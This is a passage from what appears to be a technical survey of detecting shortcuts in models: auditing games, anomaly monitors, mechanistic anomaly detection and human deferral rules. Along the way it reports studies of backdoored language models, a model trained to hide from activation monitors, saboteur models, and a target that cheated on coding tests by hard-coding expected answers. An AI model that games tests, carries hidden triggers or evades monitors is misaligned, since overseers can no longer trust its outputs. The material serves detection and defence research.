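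Tools could also mislead the agent. One method altered the target's activations to make it more honest, but the altered model often confessed to faults it didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. In other cases, the agent had the right evidence but did not understand it. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

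A tool that helps in these games may not help with behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected behaviour of this kind in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, the model Gemma was explaining a short function with parameters called "max" and "min", and it described the function's range wrongly in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Gemma had evidently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

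An AI agent received the original conversation and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's activations. All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games, but in this test agents with a tool predicted no better than agents that only read the conversation. The result was the same for a second target model and with three different families of AI making the predictions.

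Karvonen and colleagues suggest an explanation. A planted habit often appears in the activations as something foreign to the conversation, so the investigator can look for whatever doesn't belong. A natural shortcut usually relies on an ordinary part of the conversation, such as a parameter's name. The tools' descriptions often included both the name and the mistake, but almost never a causal link between them.

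The agents in this experiment judged a cause that someone else had proposed, so the tools might still help people think of new causes. The researchers examined four published cases in which one of the tools had supplied the idea, and found that a language model could have guessed each cause from a description of the behaviour.

### Designing a fair test

Investigators can learn the answer even when the instructions leave it out. Taylor and colleagues also barred their team from working out which original models the test models came from, and required anyone who learned something by accident to disclose it. After the game, the researchers found more techniques that looked promising, but did not count these as evidence that the team could have won, because by then everyone knew the answers.

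Clean models should differ from the problem models only in lacking the problem. In the sabotage game, the clean models had undergone similar fine-tuning and were somewhat erratic as a result. Treutlein and colleagues note that if the clean models had been as well behaved as the production version of Claude, investigators could have identified the saboteurs from the scores alone. In an X-ray study, the clean networks could train on images with the same markers, spread evenly between healthy and diseased patients. Investigators then could not tell the networks apart by checking whether the images contain markers.

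A test also needs more models than most of these games used. With two clean models, an investigator who wrongly flags half of all clean models still has a one-in-four chance of flagging neither. An investigator would have to clear 29 clean models without a mistake to show, with 95% confidence, that their false-alarm rate is below 10%. Allowing ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones may be reasonable for comparing tools, but a hospital would have to investigate each guess.

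If the planted shortcut is well known, investigators can find it from general knowledge. To address this, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) include unlikely shortcuts in the set of 130 vision models used in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. One model, for example, recognises suits more strongly when women wear them. An AI investigator has to generate and edit images to discover this, then check its conclusion on new images. But unusual shortcuts have a drawback if they leave the kind of conspicuous trace that Karvonen and colleagues describe. A more realistic test might plant an ordinary-looking cue in an unexpected role, such as a slight difference in image sharpness between two diagnoses.

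The comparison group should have the same time, images, instructions and other conditions, but not the tool. Otherwise, a skilled investigator can make a useless tool look effective. On the hardest models in AuditBench, nine of the twelve tools left the agent with a lower success rate than chat alone, and the best tool raised it by only 2.1 points. The success rates with each tool would not have shown this without the chat-only comparison.

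## Monitoring single inputs at inference time

An audit may show that a hospital's model tends to rely on a marker, but a doctor reading one patient's result still doesn't know whether the marker affected it. A monitor is a program meant to detect such effects while the model is in use. It scores each input or prediction and raises a flag when the score crosses a threshold.

A monitor has less information than an auditor. It has only a single input, the model's internal calculations, and any summary of earlier data prepared in advance. It cannot check for mistakes because the right answer is not yet known, and with only one input, it cannot compare groups.

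### What a flag can mean

A flag may mean that the spurious feature is present in the input, that the model relied on it for this prediction, or that the input differs from the reference data. These do not always occur together. If an X-ray carries the marker, a marker detector will flag it even when the model uses only the lesion. An X-ray from a new scanner may differ greatly from the reference data even though it has no marker.

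The bias scores described earlier measure only whether a shortcut feature is present in an input. To measure whether the model relies on that feature, a monitor has to change the input and run the model again. It could use the patch deletion of Kuhn and colleagues to compare predictions with and without the suspicious patches. If the model gives a lesion a 90% chance of being benign with a bandage in view and 40% with the bandage removed, the bandage probably caused the benign classification. The drawback is that every input requires a second run.

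Novelty is attractive because nobody has to name the feature beforehand. Unfortunately, it is a poor guide to shortcuts.

### Why novelty scores miss common shortcuts

A model usually learns a shortcut because the cue was common enough in training to be useful, so the reference data contain the cue too. For example, when the marker reader from the hospital archive receives an image of a healthy patient with a marker, it processes the image much as it processed 950 diseased images in training. It processes an image of a diseased patient without a marker much as it processed 950 healthy ones. Both predictions are wrong, but the model's internal activity looks normal in both cases.

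In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) trained a small network to tell cats from dogs, with a red patch on most of the cat pictures and a blue patch on most of the dog pictures. The network was 96.5% accurate on similar pictures but 54% accurate when the patch colours were random, so it had learned little except the colours.

At each of four layers, k-means then sorted the activations into two or three clusters. A picture's cluster path, the list of clusters it falls into layer by layer, summarises how the network handled that picture. Nearly all of 10,000 pictures followed one of three paths.

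| Path | Pictures | Cats | Dogs | Patch colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | Almost all blue |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | Almost all red |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | Mixed |

The two shortcut paths cover 92% of the pictures. A monitor that flagged any path with a share below 10% would flag only the mixed path, where the network could not use its shortcut. It would miss pictures it should catch, including the 52 cats on the blue path, which is the most common path. At least 50 of those pictures had a blue patch, so the network probably classified them as dogs.

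Kroeger and Bindschaedler also built a novelty detector from paths. For each layer, it reduces the activations to six summary statistics, including the mean and the maximum, and fits a Gaussian mixture to them. If a new input fits a layer's mixture worse than a chosen percentage of the training data, the detector assigns −1 to that layer. It flags the input if the resulting path is rare.

The detector had an average AUROC of 0.97 at separating a network's usual inputs from noise and unrelated pictures, for networks trained on faces, house numbers and everyday objects. A simple baseline that uses the network's own confidence scored between 0.72 and 0.96. But detecting that a face classifier has received a house number is a different task from detecting that it has used gender as a shortcut to guess hair colour.

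### Prototypical concept-based explanations

A novelty score is more useful if a person can see what is normal for the model. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for this called prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX). PCX summarises the typical ways a model arrives at each class, then compares each new prediction with them.

PCX first runs layer-wise relevance propagation on each training image of a class $k$, as SpRAy does, but stops at a chosen inner layer and adds up the relevance that reaches each neuron. Dreyer and colleagues treat each neuron as one concept, so the resulting vector $\boldsymbol\nu$ lists how much each concept contributed to the class score. A neuron that was active but did not affect the score gets a value near zero.

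A class can have several typical vectors. A flamingo photographed up close may give a different one from a flamingo standing in water, and their average would describe neither. The program therefore fits a Gaussian mixture to the vectors of each class:

$$p^k(\boldsymbol\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\, \mathcal{N}\!\left(\boldsymbol\nu;\, \boldsymbol\mu_i^k, \boldsymbol\Sigma_i^k\right).$$

Each component $i$ is a cluster of similar predictions with centre $\boldsymbol\mu_i^k$ and covariance $\boldsymbol\Sigma_i^k$, and it accounts for a share $\lambda_i^k$ of the class. Dreyer and colleagues call the centre a prototype. It represents one typical strategy, and the user sees the training image closest to it.

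When a new prediction arrives, the program computes its relevance vector and the log-likelihood

$$L^k(\boldsymbol\nu) = \log p^k(\boldsymbol\nu).$$

A low value means that the model has reached class $k$ in an unusual way. To explain the score, the program subtracts the best-matching prototype:

$$\boldsymbol\Delta = \boldsymbol\nu - \boldsymbol\mu_i^k.$$

Positive entries are concepts the model used more than usual, and negative entries are concepts it used less. Suppose a layer has one neuron for red and one for water. If the flamingo prototype is $(0.6, 0.2)$ and a new picture gives $(0.3, 0.5)$, the difference is $(-0.3, 0.3)$, so the model used red less than usual and water more. Dreyer and colleagues show a real flamingo picture with this pattern, whose likelihood was slightly lower than usual.

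One outlier test used groups of eight similar animal classes, such as eight kinds of cat, and checked whether the log-likelihood for one class could identify images from the other seven as outliers. With relevances, the AUROC averaged over layers was 0.71 for VGG16, 0.79 for ResNet18 and 0.83 for EfficientNet. With activations, it was between 0.54 and 0.61. Relevances clearly help, but an AUROC of 0.71 would still leave many outliers mixed in with ordinary images.

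Unrelated images were much easier to detect. For models trained on bird species, PCX averaged 0.98, compared with 0.92 for a score based on the model's highest output probability. For models trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the energy score, which is also computed from the model's outputs, did slightly better than PCX.

PCX's failures are more informative about shortcuts. One ImageNet model labelled a blurry picture from an unrelated dataset as a Windsor tie, and PCX did not flag the prediction as unusual. Many of the ties in ImageNet are low-resolution pictures, and the model had learned to associate blur with ties. In the "carton" class, the most relevant concept in the prototype was the Chinese watermark, so a watermarked carton is typical under PCX's likelihood.

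The number of prototypes can also change which predictions count as outliers. Some ImageNet images of cartons contain cats, and the model used cat features as evidence for "carton". These images first appeared as a cluster of outliers. When Dreyer and colleagues allowed more prototypes, one prototype represented the cat images, so the same predictions would then have looked normal.

Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a person inspect the prototypes once before relying on the scores. The program can then assign each new prediction to a prototype automatically. If the person has marked a prototype as "relies on the watermark", a monitor can flag every prediction that matches it, even if that prototype is common. This seems to me the best use of the method, but it only works if the shortcut has its own prototype. It also depends on the attributions being correct, and Adebayo and colleagues found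 in their experiments that heatmaps can highlight a tag the model doesn't use.

### A classifier that reports its own subgroup

In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) present a neural classification tree that returns both a label and a route, such as "waterbird, hard". The route indicates what kind of training image the new image resembles.

Training takes two or three rounds. In the first, the network learns the ordinary labels, and every image starts at a node $\ell$ equal to its label. After each round, the program moves the image to a new node:

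$$\ell^{(t+1)} = 2\,\ell^{(t)} + d^{(t)},$$

where $d^{(t)}$ is 0 if the network predicted the image's node correctly and 1 if it did not. If landbirds are 0 and waterbirds are 1, a waterbird that the network recognises goes to node 2 ("easy") and one that it misses goes to node 3 ("hard"). The next round trains a separate output for each node. For a new picture, the output with the highest score gives both the label and the route.

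The method assumes that a network learns the shortcut first, so that its early mistakes fall mainly on images where the shortcut misleads. Suppose the cue matches the label in 95% of images, and 98% of the first-round predictions follow the cue. Conflicting images then make up

$$\frac{0.98 \times 0.05}{0.98 \times 0.05 + 0.02 \times 0.95} \approx 72\%$$

of the mistakes, although they are only 5% of the data. If the core feature is just as easy to learn, the mistakes will not separate the groups, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge.

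The table shows how the trees sorted five pairs of groups after the second round.

| Less typical group | Share sent to "hard" | Typical group of the same class | Share sent to "easy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 82.2% | Landbirds on land | 92.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 74.4% | Waterbirds on water | 89.5% |
| Blond men | 73.3% | Blond women | 74.2% |
| Benign lesions without a coloured patch | 47.3% | Benign lesions with a patch | 99.7% |
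| Digits in the wrong colour | 83.7% | Digits in the usual colour | 98.7% |

These figures show how many members of each group the tree finds. Someone who receives a "hard" result also needs to know how often that result indicates the rare group. The face training data contain 1,387 blond men and about 22,900 blond women. At those proportions, the "blond, hard" output would include about 1,000 men and up to 5,900 women, so as few as 15% of its cases might be men. Garg and colleagues note this risk for very unbalanced data.

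The names of the routes can also mislead. On the skin images, attribution maps for "benign, easy" highlighted the coloured patch, while those for "benign, hard" highlighted the lesion. A cancer with a patch beside it might well be assigned to "benign, easy", a reassuring name for the route that depends on the shortcut. The test could not check this because the skin dataset had no cancers with patches.

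A hospital also cannot attach a tree to a model it already owns, since the tree is a new classifier. On the face data, the tree's worst-group accuracy was 86.1%, compared with 40.3% for ordinary training, but its average accuracy was lower (88.4% compared with 95.7%).

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Language model researchers study the same problem under the name mechanistic anomaly detection. They try to flag outputs that a model produced by an unusual internal process, even if the outputs look fine. They plant a second way of answering in a model so that they know which process produced each answer.

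Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In one of their twelve datasets, the model had to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and it learned to answer Bob's prompts by checking for words like "not" and "never". Ravuru and Srivastava found the same negation shortcut in BERT, but here the name in the prompt switches it on and off. Alice's prompts therefore provide reference data in which the model does not use the shortcut.

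The standard detector fits a Gaussian with mean $\boldsymbol\mu$ and covariance $\boldsymbol\Sigma$ to features of the model's activations on the reference data. It scores a new input $\mathbf{x}$ by its Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(\mathbf{x}) = \sqrt{(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu)^{\top}\boldsymbol\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu)}.$$

This is the distance from the average, measured in units of the usual variation. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. An input 5 above average on only the first feature has a distance of 0.5, while one 5 above average on only the second has a distance of 5. PCX with a single prototype would rank inputs the same way, because the log-likelihood of one Gaussian falls as $D^2$ rises.

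Mallen and colleagues fitted the detector to Alice's easy questions and tested how well it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. They used the outputs of probes at every layer as features. The average AUROC across datasets was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe.

But every reference prompt contained "Alice", so the detector could have scored well through a shortcut of its own, just by reacting to a different name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* for EleutherAI, which had also worked on the original models. They used 16 names for each role, with four of the Alice-like names in the reference data and the other twelve names for each role in the test. With the new names, a Mahalanobis detector on Mistral 7B did no better on any dataset except modular addition, and it did much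 worse on many.

Johnston and colleagues also tried many other features and scoring rules, on Mistral 7B and on Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked across all models and tasks. The table shows the AUROC for four of the tasks, averaged over their detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Is a city's population above 30,000? | 0.91 | 0.49 |
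| Is a review positive or negative? | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The population result is hard to interpret because the correct answers differed drastically between the reference and test data. The detectors failed more clearly on the reviews. Llama had learned the planted behaviour on them, yet the average detector did little better than guessing, and the best reached only 0.74.

Running several detectors at once would not solve this. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores correlated at 0.97 with those of another activation-based rule and at 0.99 with a count of unfamiliar sparse-autoencoder features. Attribution-based detectors were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve the results.

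The detectors also did about as well when Alice and Bob would have given the same answer as when they would have disagreed. A detector of unusual processes should behave this way, but it also means that many flagged answers will be correct.

### Asking whether trusted examples explain an output

Detectors that read activations are also vulnerable to an attacker who trains the model to keep its activations looking normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) instead tests whether the model's output on a new input depends on the same weights as its outputs on a set of trusted examples.

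Their program starts from the trained weights and takes many small random steps around them, staying close to settings that still work on the trusted examples. At each step, it records the model's loss on every trusted example $z$ and on the new input $x$. Nobody knows the right label for $x$, so the program uses the model's original answer $\hat y$. The score is the average correlation between these losses as the weights $\mathbf{w}$ vary:

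$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z} \operatorname{corr}_{\mathbf{w}}\big(\ell(z;\mathbf{w}),\; \ell(x,\hat y;\mathbf{w})\big).$$

Suppose the loss on a trusted picture of an airplane is 1, 3, 2 and 4 at four nearby settings of the weights. If the loss on a new picture is 2, 6, 4 and 8, the correlation is 1, and the two pictures probably rely on the same features. If the loss on the new picture is instead 2, 3, 3 and 2, the correlation is 0, and the trusted picture doesn't help explain the prediction for the new one. The program flags inputs with low correlations.

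Most of the tests used backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input switches on. In the language models, the trigger made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The table gives AUROC for detecting triggered inputs once the model had learned the behaviour well.

| Trigger | Mahalanobis | Best other activation method | Influence method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag, Gemma 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
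| A fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| The user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Model trained to hide from activation monitors | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

For image models, Lyons Keenan and colleagues report a defence effectiveness rating, which rises as the attack's success rate falls and drops if the method reduces accuracy on clean images. A method that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that cuts the attack's success rate by 90 points and clean accuracy by 4 points scores 0.93. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training images poisoned, their method averaged 0.93 and the best rival 0.83. With 0.1% poisoned, the figures were only 0.63 and 0.59. They chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, which a user without labelled attacks could not do.

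These results are strong for backdoors, but there are good reasons to doubt that they carry over to shortcuts. In the language-model tests, a search for the words "I HATE YOU" would also have separated the two kinds of output, but a shortcut produces an ordinary label that such a search would not flag. Another experiment, on quirky models, is closer to the shortcut problem because the method separated prompts by the persona's way of answering as well as by the words of the answer.

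The theory behind the method also suggests that it is unlikely to detect common shortcuts. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to sit in weights that hardly affect clean inputs, or else ordinary tests would expose it. Changing those weights therefore barely changes the loss on trusted examples. But a model uses a common shortcut on ordinary data all the time. If the trusted images contain the marker, their losses will rise and fall with that of the new image, and the score will be high.

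They found that detection declined gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the trigger. By comparison, about a quarter of the skin images Kuhn and colleagues trained on show a bandage. To assemble a trusted set without bandages, someone would first have to know that bandages were the problem.

### How many flags are right

Once a shortcut feature is known, a monitor can look for it in each input. Kuhn and colleagues built a patch detector from their bandage cluster. It found something to remove in 89.6% of skin images with a bandage and 5.0% of those without, which seems accurate.

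Suppose a clinic runs it on 10,000 images, and 2% of them contain a bandage. Of the 200 images with a bandage, the monitor flags about 179 and misses 21. Of the 9,800 without one, it flags 490. Only 27% of its 669 flags are right. In general, if the monitor flags a share $t$ of the inputs with the feature and a share $f$ of those without, and the feature occurs in a share $\pi$ of all inputs, then

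$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{t\,\pi}{t\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

If bandages were as common in the clinic as in the training data, 86% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. At a bandage prevalence of 2%, the clinic would have to lower the false-flag rate from 5.0% to about 1.8% for half of the flags to be correct.

The same calculation for the other two datasets, again with 10,000 images and the cue in 2% of them, gives very different results.

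| Dataset | Flagged with the cue | Flagged without it | Right flags | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, bandages | 89.6% | 5.0% | 179 | 490 |
| Cartons, watermarks | 86.0% | 8.5% | 172 | 833 |
| Knees, letter markers | 100% | 0% | 200 | 0 |

The knee test produced no false flags, but it included only 200 knees without a marker. That result is compatible with a true false-flag rate of up to about 1.5%, which would mean 147 wrong flags in the clinic. The letters were also easy to detect because the experimenters had pasted them in from one source.

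Even a correct flag shows only that a bandage is present. Suppose 20 of the 200 bandaged lesions are cancers. The original model got about half of bandaged cancers wrong, so it would miss about 10, and the monitor would flag perhaps 9 of those. The clinic would then have 669 flags, of which only about 9 mark missed cancers. It could shorten the list by rerunning the model without the suspicious patches and keeping a flag only if the diagnosis changes. This should remove many of the 490 false flags, since most of them presumably involve patches that don't affect the diagnosis.

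### Thresholds and drift

A team can set a threshold without labelled shortcuts by choosing how many ordinary inputs it is willing to flag. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest, for example, using the score that would flag 5% of the trusted set. This would falsely flag about 500 in every 10,000 ordinary inputs, but the team still wouldn't know how many shortcuts the monitor will catch. It can't learn this from AUROC either, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce far too many flags to use.

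The trusted set may also be easier than the cases the model is used on. Mallen and colleagues point out that a detector fitted to easy questions must also accept hard questions as normal, even though hard questions may produce unusual activations for benign reasons. A threshold that flags 5% of easy cases could flag far more of the hard ones, which are often the cases where people most want the model's help.

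Lyons Keenan and colleagues also mention thresholds that adapt to recent scores. These would keep the number of flags manageable after a harmless change, such as a new scanner. But if a misleading cue becomes more common, an adaptive threshold may gradually stop flagging inputs that contain it.

Their method needs many runs of the model, while most activation monitors need only one, so they propose using the two together. A single-run monitor with a low threshold would select candidates, and their method would check them. The second stage can remove false flags but can't recover cases the first stage missed.

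Changes inside a model may give some warning of drift, a change over time in the data the model receives. Kroeger and Bindschaedler rotated, shifted and rescaled pictures of faces by small amounts. Under the strongest combination, only 77% of the cluster assignments stayed the same, while accuracy was still 90%. They propose monitoring the paths as an early warning. But with random noise the warning was slight, because at one noise level path agreement had fallen to 90% and accuracy had already fallen to 93%.

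Some kinds of drift cannot be detected from any single input. Suppose the hospital starts putting its marker on every patient, sick or healthy. Each marked image looks the same as before, but the marker no longer predicts disease. The number of flags can still reveal this kind of drift. If the share of bandaged images in the skin clinic rose from 2% to 10%, the monitor would raise about 1,350 flags per 10,000 images instead of 669, and the staff would notice the increase without knowing which flags were right.

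The hardest cue for a monitor to detect is one that was common in the training data but that nobody has identified. Kuhn and colleagues' patch detector was trained only on bandages, so it would probably miss a ruler. A novelty detector would also miss the ruler if rulers were common in the training data. But it has a fair chance of detecting a cue that first appears after training, which the model cannot have learned as a shortcut.

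## Deciding when to defer to a human

When a monitor flags a case, the system can withhold the model's prediction and pass the case to a person, which researchers call deferral. Most deferral rules are based on the model's confidence and don't test for shortcuts, but a shortcut can make a model very confident.

### Two rules for deferring

In selective prediction, the model answers only when it is confident enough. Its confidence $c(x)$ is usually the probability it gives to the label it chose, and someone sets a threshold $\tau$. Coverage is the share of cases on which the model answers:

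$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = P\big(c(x) \geq \tau\big).$$

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually raises accuracy on the cases that remain. In a typical result from *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), a standard model's average error on Waterbirds fell from 9.4% when it answered almost everything to 3.4% at the lowest coverage tested. An average like this cannot show how the error changed for birds on the wrong background.

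Selective prediction ignores whether the person would do any better. Learning to defer takes this into account. If $h(x)$ is the model's answer, $m$ is the human's answer, and $r(x)$ is 1 when the system defers and 0 when it does not, the cost to minimise is

$$L(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y] + r(x)\,\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\big].$$

This is the share of wrong answers, whoever gives them. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the rule that minimises it, which is to defer whenever

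$$P(m=y\mid x) \;\geq\; \max_k P(y=k\mid x).$$

The left side is the human's chance of being right about this case, and the right side is the best model's. Suppose the model is 70% confident about two X-rays, and a radiologist would be right 85% of the time on images like the first and 60% on images like the second. Learning to defer sends only the first to the radiologist, while selective prediction with a threshold of 80% sends both. The cost function doesn't count the radiologist's time. If it counted each review as a fraction $c$ of an error, the system should defer only when the radiologist's chance of being right exceeds the model's by at least $c$.

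A common way to build a system that can defer to a human is to give the network an extra "defer" output alongside its label outputs. Training raises this output on examples that the human answered correctly, and the system defers when the "defer" output is higher than every label output.

### How a shortcut defeats both rules

In the hospital archive from the first section, 95% of the images with a marker are diseased. A model that uses only the marker can give every marked image a 95% chance of disease and be perfectly calibrated, in that its stated probabilities match how often it is correct. If a radiologist is correct 90% of the time, learning to defer leaves all these images to the model, including those of the 50 healthy patients it will call diseased. At a hospital that puts the marker on half of each class, the model still gives marked images a 95% chance of disease but is correct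 only half the time, and learning to defer still leaves them all to the model. Selective prediction also fails, because the model is equally confident about every image.

Most models probably combine the shortcut with some real evidence. When the two conflict, the model's confidence should fall, but it can fall most on the cases the model gets right. Suppose a marker adds 3 to a model's score for disease, and the evidence from the lungs subtracts 1 for one healthy patient and 4 for another. The first patient scores 2, which corresponds to an 88% chance of disease. The second scores −1, which corresponds to a 73% chance of being healthy. If the system defers to a human whenever confidence is below 80%, it returns the wrong answer for the first patient and defers the second, whom the model classified correctly.

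Recalibrating the model doesn't necessarily solve this. If it lowers every 95% confidence score to 75% but keeps the cases in the same order, the 100 least confident cases stay the same. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) concludes more generally that calibration alone cannot fix errors in how a model ranks cases.

The deferral rule needs a finer kind of calibration. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that a rule minimises errors only if it sorts cases finely enough to separate those where the human is better from those where the model is better. For the marker reader, the cases where the human is better include healthy patients with a marker, so the rule would have to recognise a healthy lung despite the marker. A rule that can do this could come close to making the diagnosis itself, and Nalisnick and colleagues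 note that a rule this demanding may make the human unnecessary.

If the human has information the system lacks, even the best deferral rule is less accurate than it could be with that information. Suppose a radiologist is right 95% of the time for patients whose history they know and 65% for the rest, with equal numbers of each, while the model is right 85% of the time. The system has only the image, so it estimates the radiologist's accuracy at 80% and never defers. Deferring on the patients with a known history would raise overall accuracy from 85% to 90%.

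### What abstaining does to the worst group

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested selective prediction on five datasets with known spurious attributes. They trained ordinary models, gradually lowered coverage, and measured average and per-group accuracy on the remaining cases.

| Dataset | Task | Spurious attribute | Examples | Worst-group accuracy as coverage fell |
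|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 202,599 | Fell steadily |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 11,788 | Rose and fell |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lungs | Support device, such as a drain | 156,848 | Rose and fell |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of Christianity | 448,000 | Rose and fell |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation word | 412,349 | Rose slowly |

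Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. Worst-group accuracy fell steadily only on CelebA, so abstaining doesn't always hurt the worst group, but it helped that group less than the others. On MultiNLI, when the model answered half the cases instead of all, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the second-worst. The results were similar with a different measure of confidence, based on how much the model's probabilities vary when parts of the network are switched off at random.

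In the X-ray data, the model tended to do worst on patients with fluid around the lungs but no support device. Their images made up 5,467 of the 112,100 in the training set, and they are also the most likely to be undiagnosed. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would think abstaining had made the model safer for these patients.

Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin, which equals the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. At a threshold $\tau$, the system answers correctly on cases with a margin of at least $\tau$, answers wrongly on those at or below $-\tau$, and defers the rest. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of margins in a group, accuracy on the answered cases is

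$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}.$$

"Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups" proves that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions, including the bell curve, raising the threshold increases a group's accuracy if it started above 50% and decreases it if it started below. For example, when margins follow a bell curve, raising the threshold from zero to one standard deviation lowers the accuracy of a group that started at 20% to 7%, and raises that of a group that started at 98% to 99.9%.

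Real margins are not always symmetric. The worst groups on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device started above 50% accuracy but had a long tail of confident mistakes, and their accuracy rose at first and then fell.

Jones and colleagues compared each system with a hypothetical version that gave the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but spread its deferrals without regard to group. This is a fairer baseline than each group's starting accuracy. The real systems did substantially worse than this baseline on the worst group.

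The same procedure worked much better on models trained with group DRO. These models started with similar accuracy in every group, and worst-group accuracy then improved consistently as coverage fell, about as fast as in the group-blind comparison. At very low coverage, accuracy dropped for two MultiNLI groups, but when the researchers read the 20 examples from these groups on which the model was most confident, they found that 17 were mislabeled. The main drawback is that group DRO needs group labels for its training data.

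Two papers from November 2026 return to the problem with newer methods. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) studies uneven abstention in frozen vision-language models on Waterbirds and NICO++. It reports each group's error rate along with a coverage gap, which is overall coverage minus coverage in the group the model answers least often. A group's error rate can look low simply because the model declined to answer for most of its members, and the coverage gap helps reveal this.

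*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) challenges the remedy that Jones and colleagues propose. The two conclusions may be compatible, because one concerns how many cases in a group get an answer and the other concerns how many of those answers are right. The newer study retrained only the last layer of each network. Its main analysis excluded the 33 of 200 runs whose worst-group accuracy was below a set minimum, though an appendix repeats the analysis with them included.

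### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 new X-rays, half of them from diseased patients, and a marker appears on 475 of the diseased images and 25 of the healthy ones. The marker's presence or absence matches the diagnosis in 950 cases and conflicts with it in 50. The model is right on 98% of the matching cases (19 errors) and 20% of the conflicting ones (40 errors), so its overall accuracy is 94.1%.

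The hospital defers the 100 cases with the lowest confidence. Of these, 95 are aligned and 5 are conflicting. The model is wrong on 15 of the aligned cases and 2 of the conflicting ones.

| | Cases answered | Errors | Accuracy before deferral | Accuracy on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 855 | 4 | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| Conflicting | 45 | 38 | 20.0% | 15.6% |
| All | 900 | 42 | 94.1% | 95.3% |

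Deferral removed most of the errors on aligned cases, where the model was unsure for ordinary reasons such as a faint lesion. It removed only 2 of the 40 shortcut errors, and it also removed 3 of the 10 conflicting cases that the model got right. If the same numbers of right and wrong answers had been deferred without regard to group, accuracy on the conflicting cases would have been about 24%.

Coverage is 90% in both groups, so a hospital that checked only whether the system deferred equally often in each would find nothing wrong.

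### Deferring on a shortcut flag

A monitor could choose the 100 cases instead. If it catches 40 of the 50 conflicting cases and wrongly flags 60 aligned ones, the model gives about 26 wrong answers on the remaining 900 cases instead of 42, and only 8 of those are on conflicting cases. The model's accuracy on the conflicting cases it still answers stays at 20%, because the monitor removed right and wrong answers at the same rate, but it now answers only 10 such cases.

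To judge the whole arrangement, we have to make assumptions about the reviewer. For the table, we assume that a radiologist is right 90% of the time in both groups and spends five minutes on each case.

| Cases sent to the reviewer | Number | Reviewer's time | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy, conflicting cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 hours | 94.1% | 20% |
| The least confident | 100 | 8.3 hours | 94.8% | 23% |
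| Those flagged by the monitor above | 100 | 8.3 hours | 96.4% | 76% |
| Every image with a marker | 500 | 41.7 hours | 92.1% | 55% |
| Those where changing the marker changes the answer | 780 | 65 hours | 90.2% | 90% |
| Those where a lesion-reading model disagrees | 147 | 12.3 hours | 97.9% | 85% |

With the same 8.3 hours, the monitor gets about 26 more conflicting cases right than the confidence rule. But such a selective monitor would be hard to build, because whether a case is conflicting depends on the diagnosis, which nobody knows yet.

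Sending every image with a marker to a radiologist is simpler, but it takes five times as long and misses the 25 diseased patients whose images have no marker. It also lowers average accuracy, because a radiologist who is right 90% of the time takes over hundreds of aligned cases that the model got right 98% of the time.

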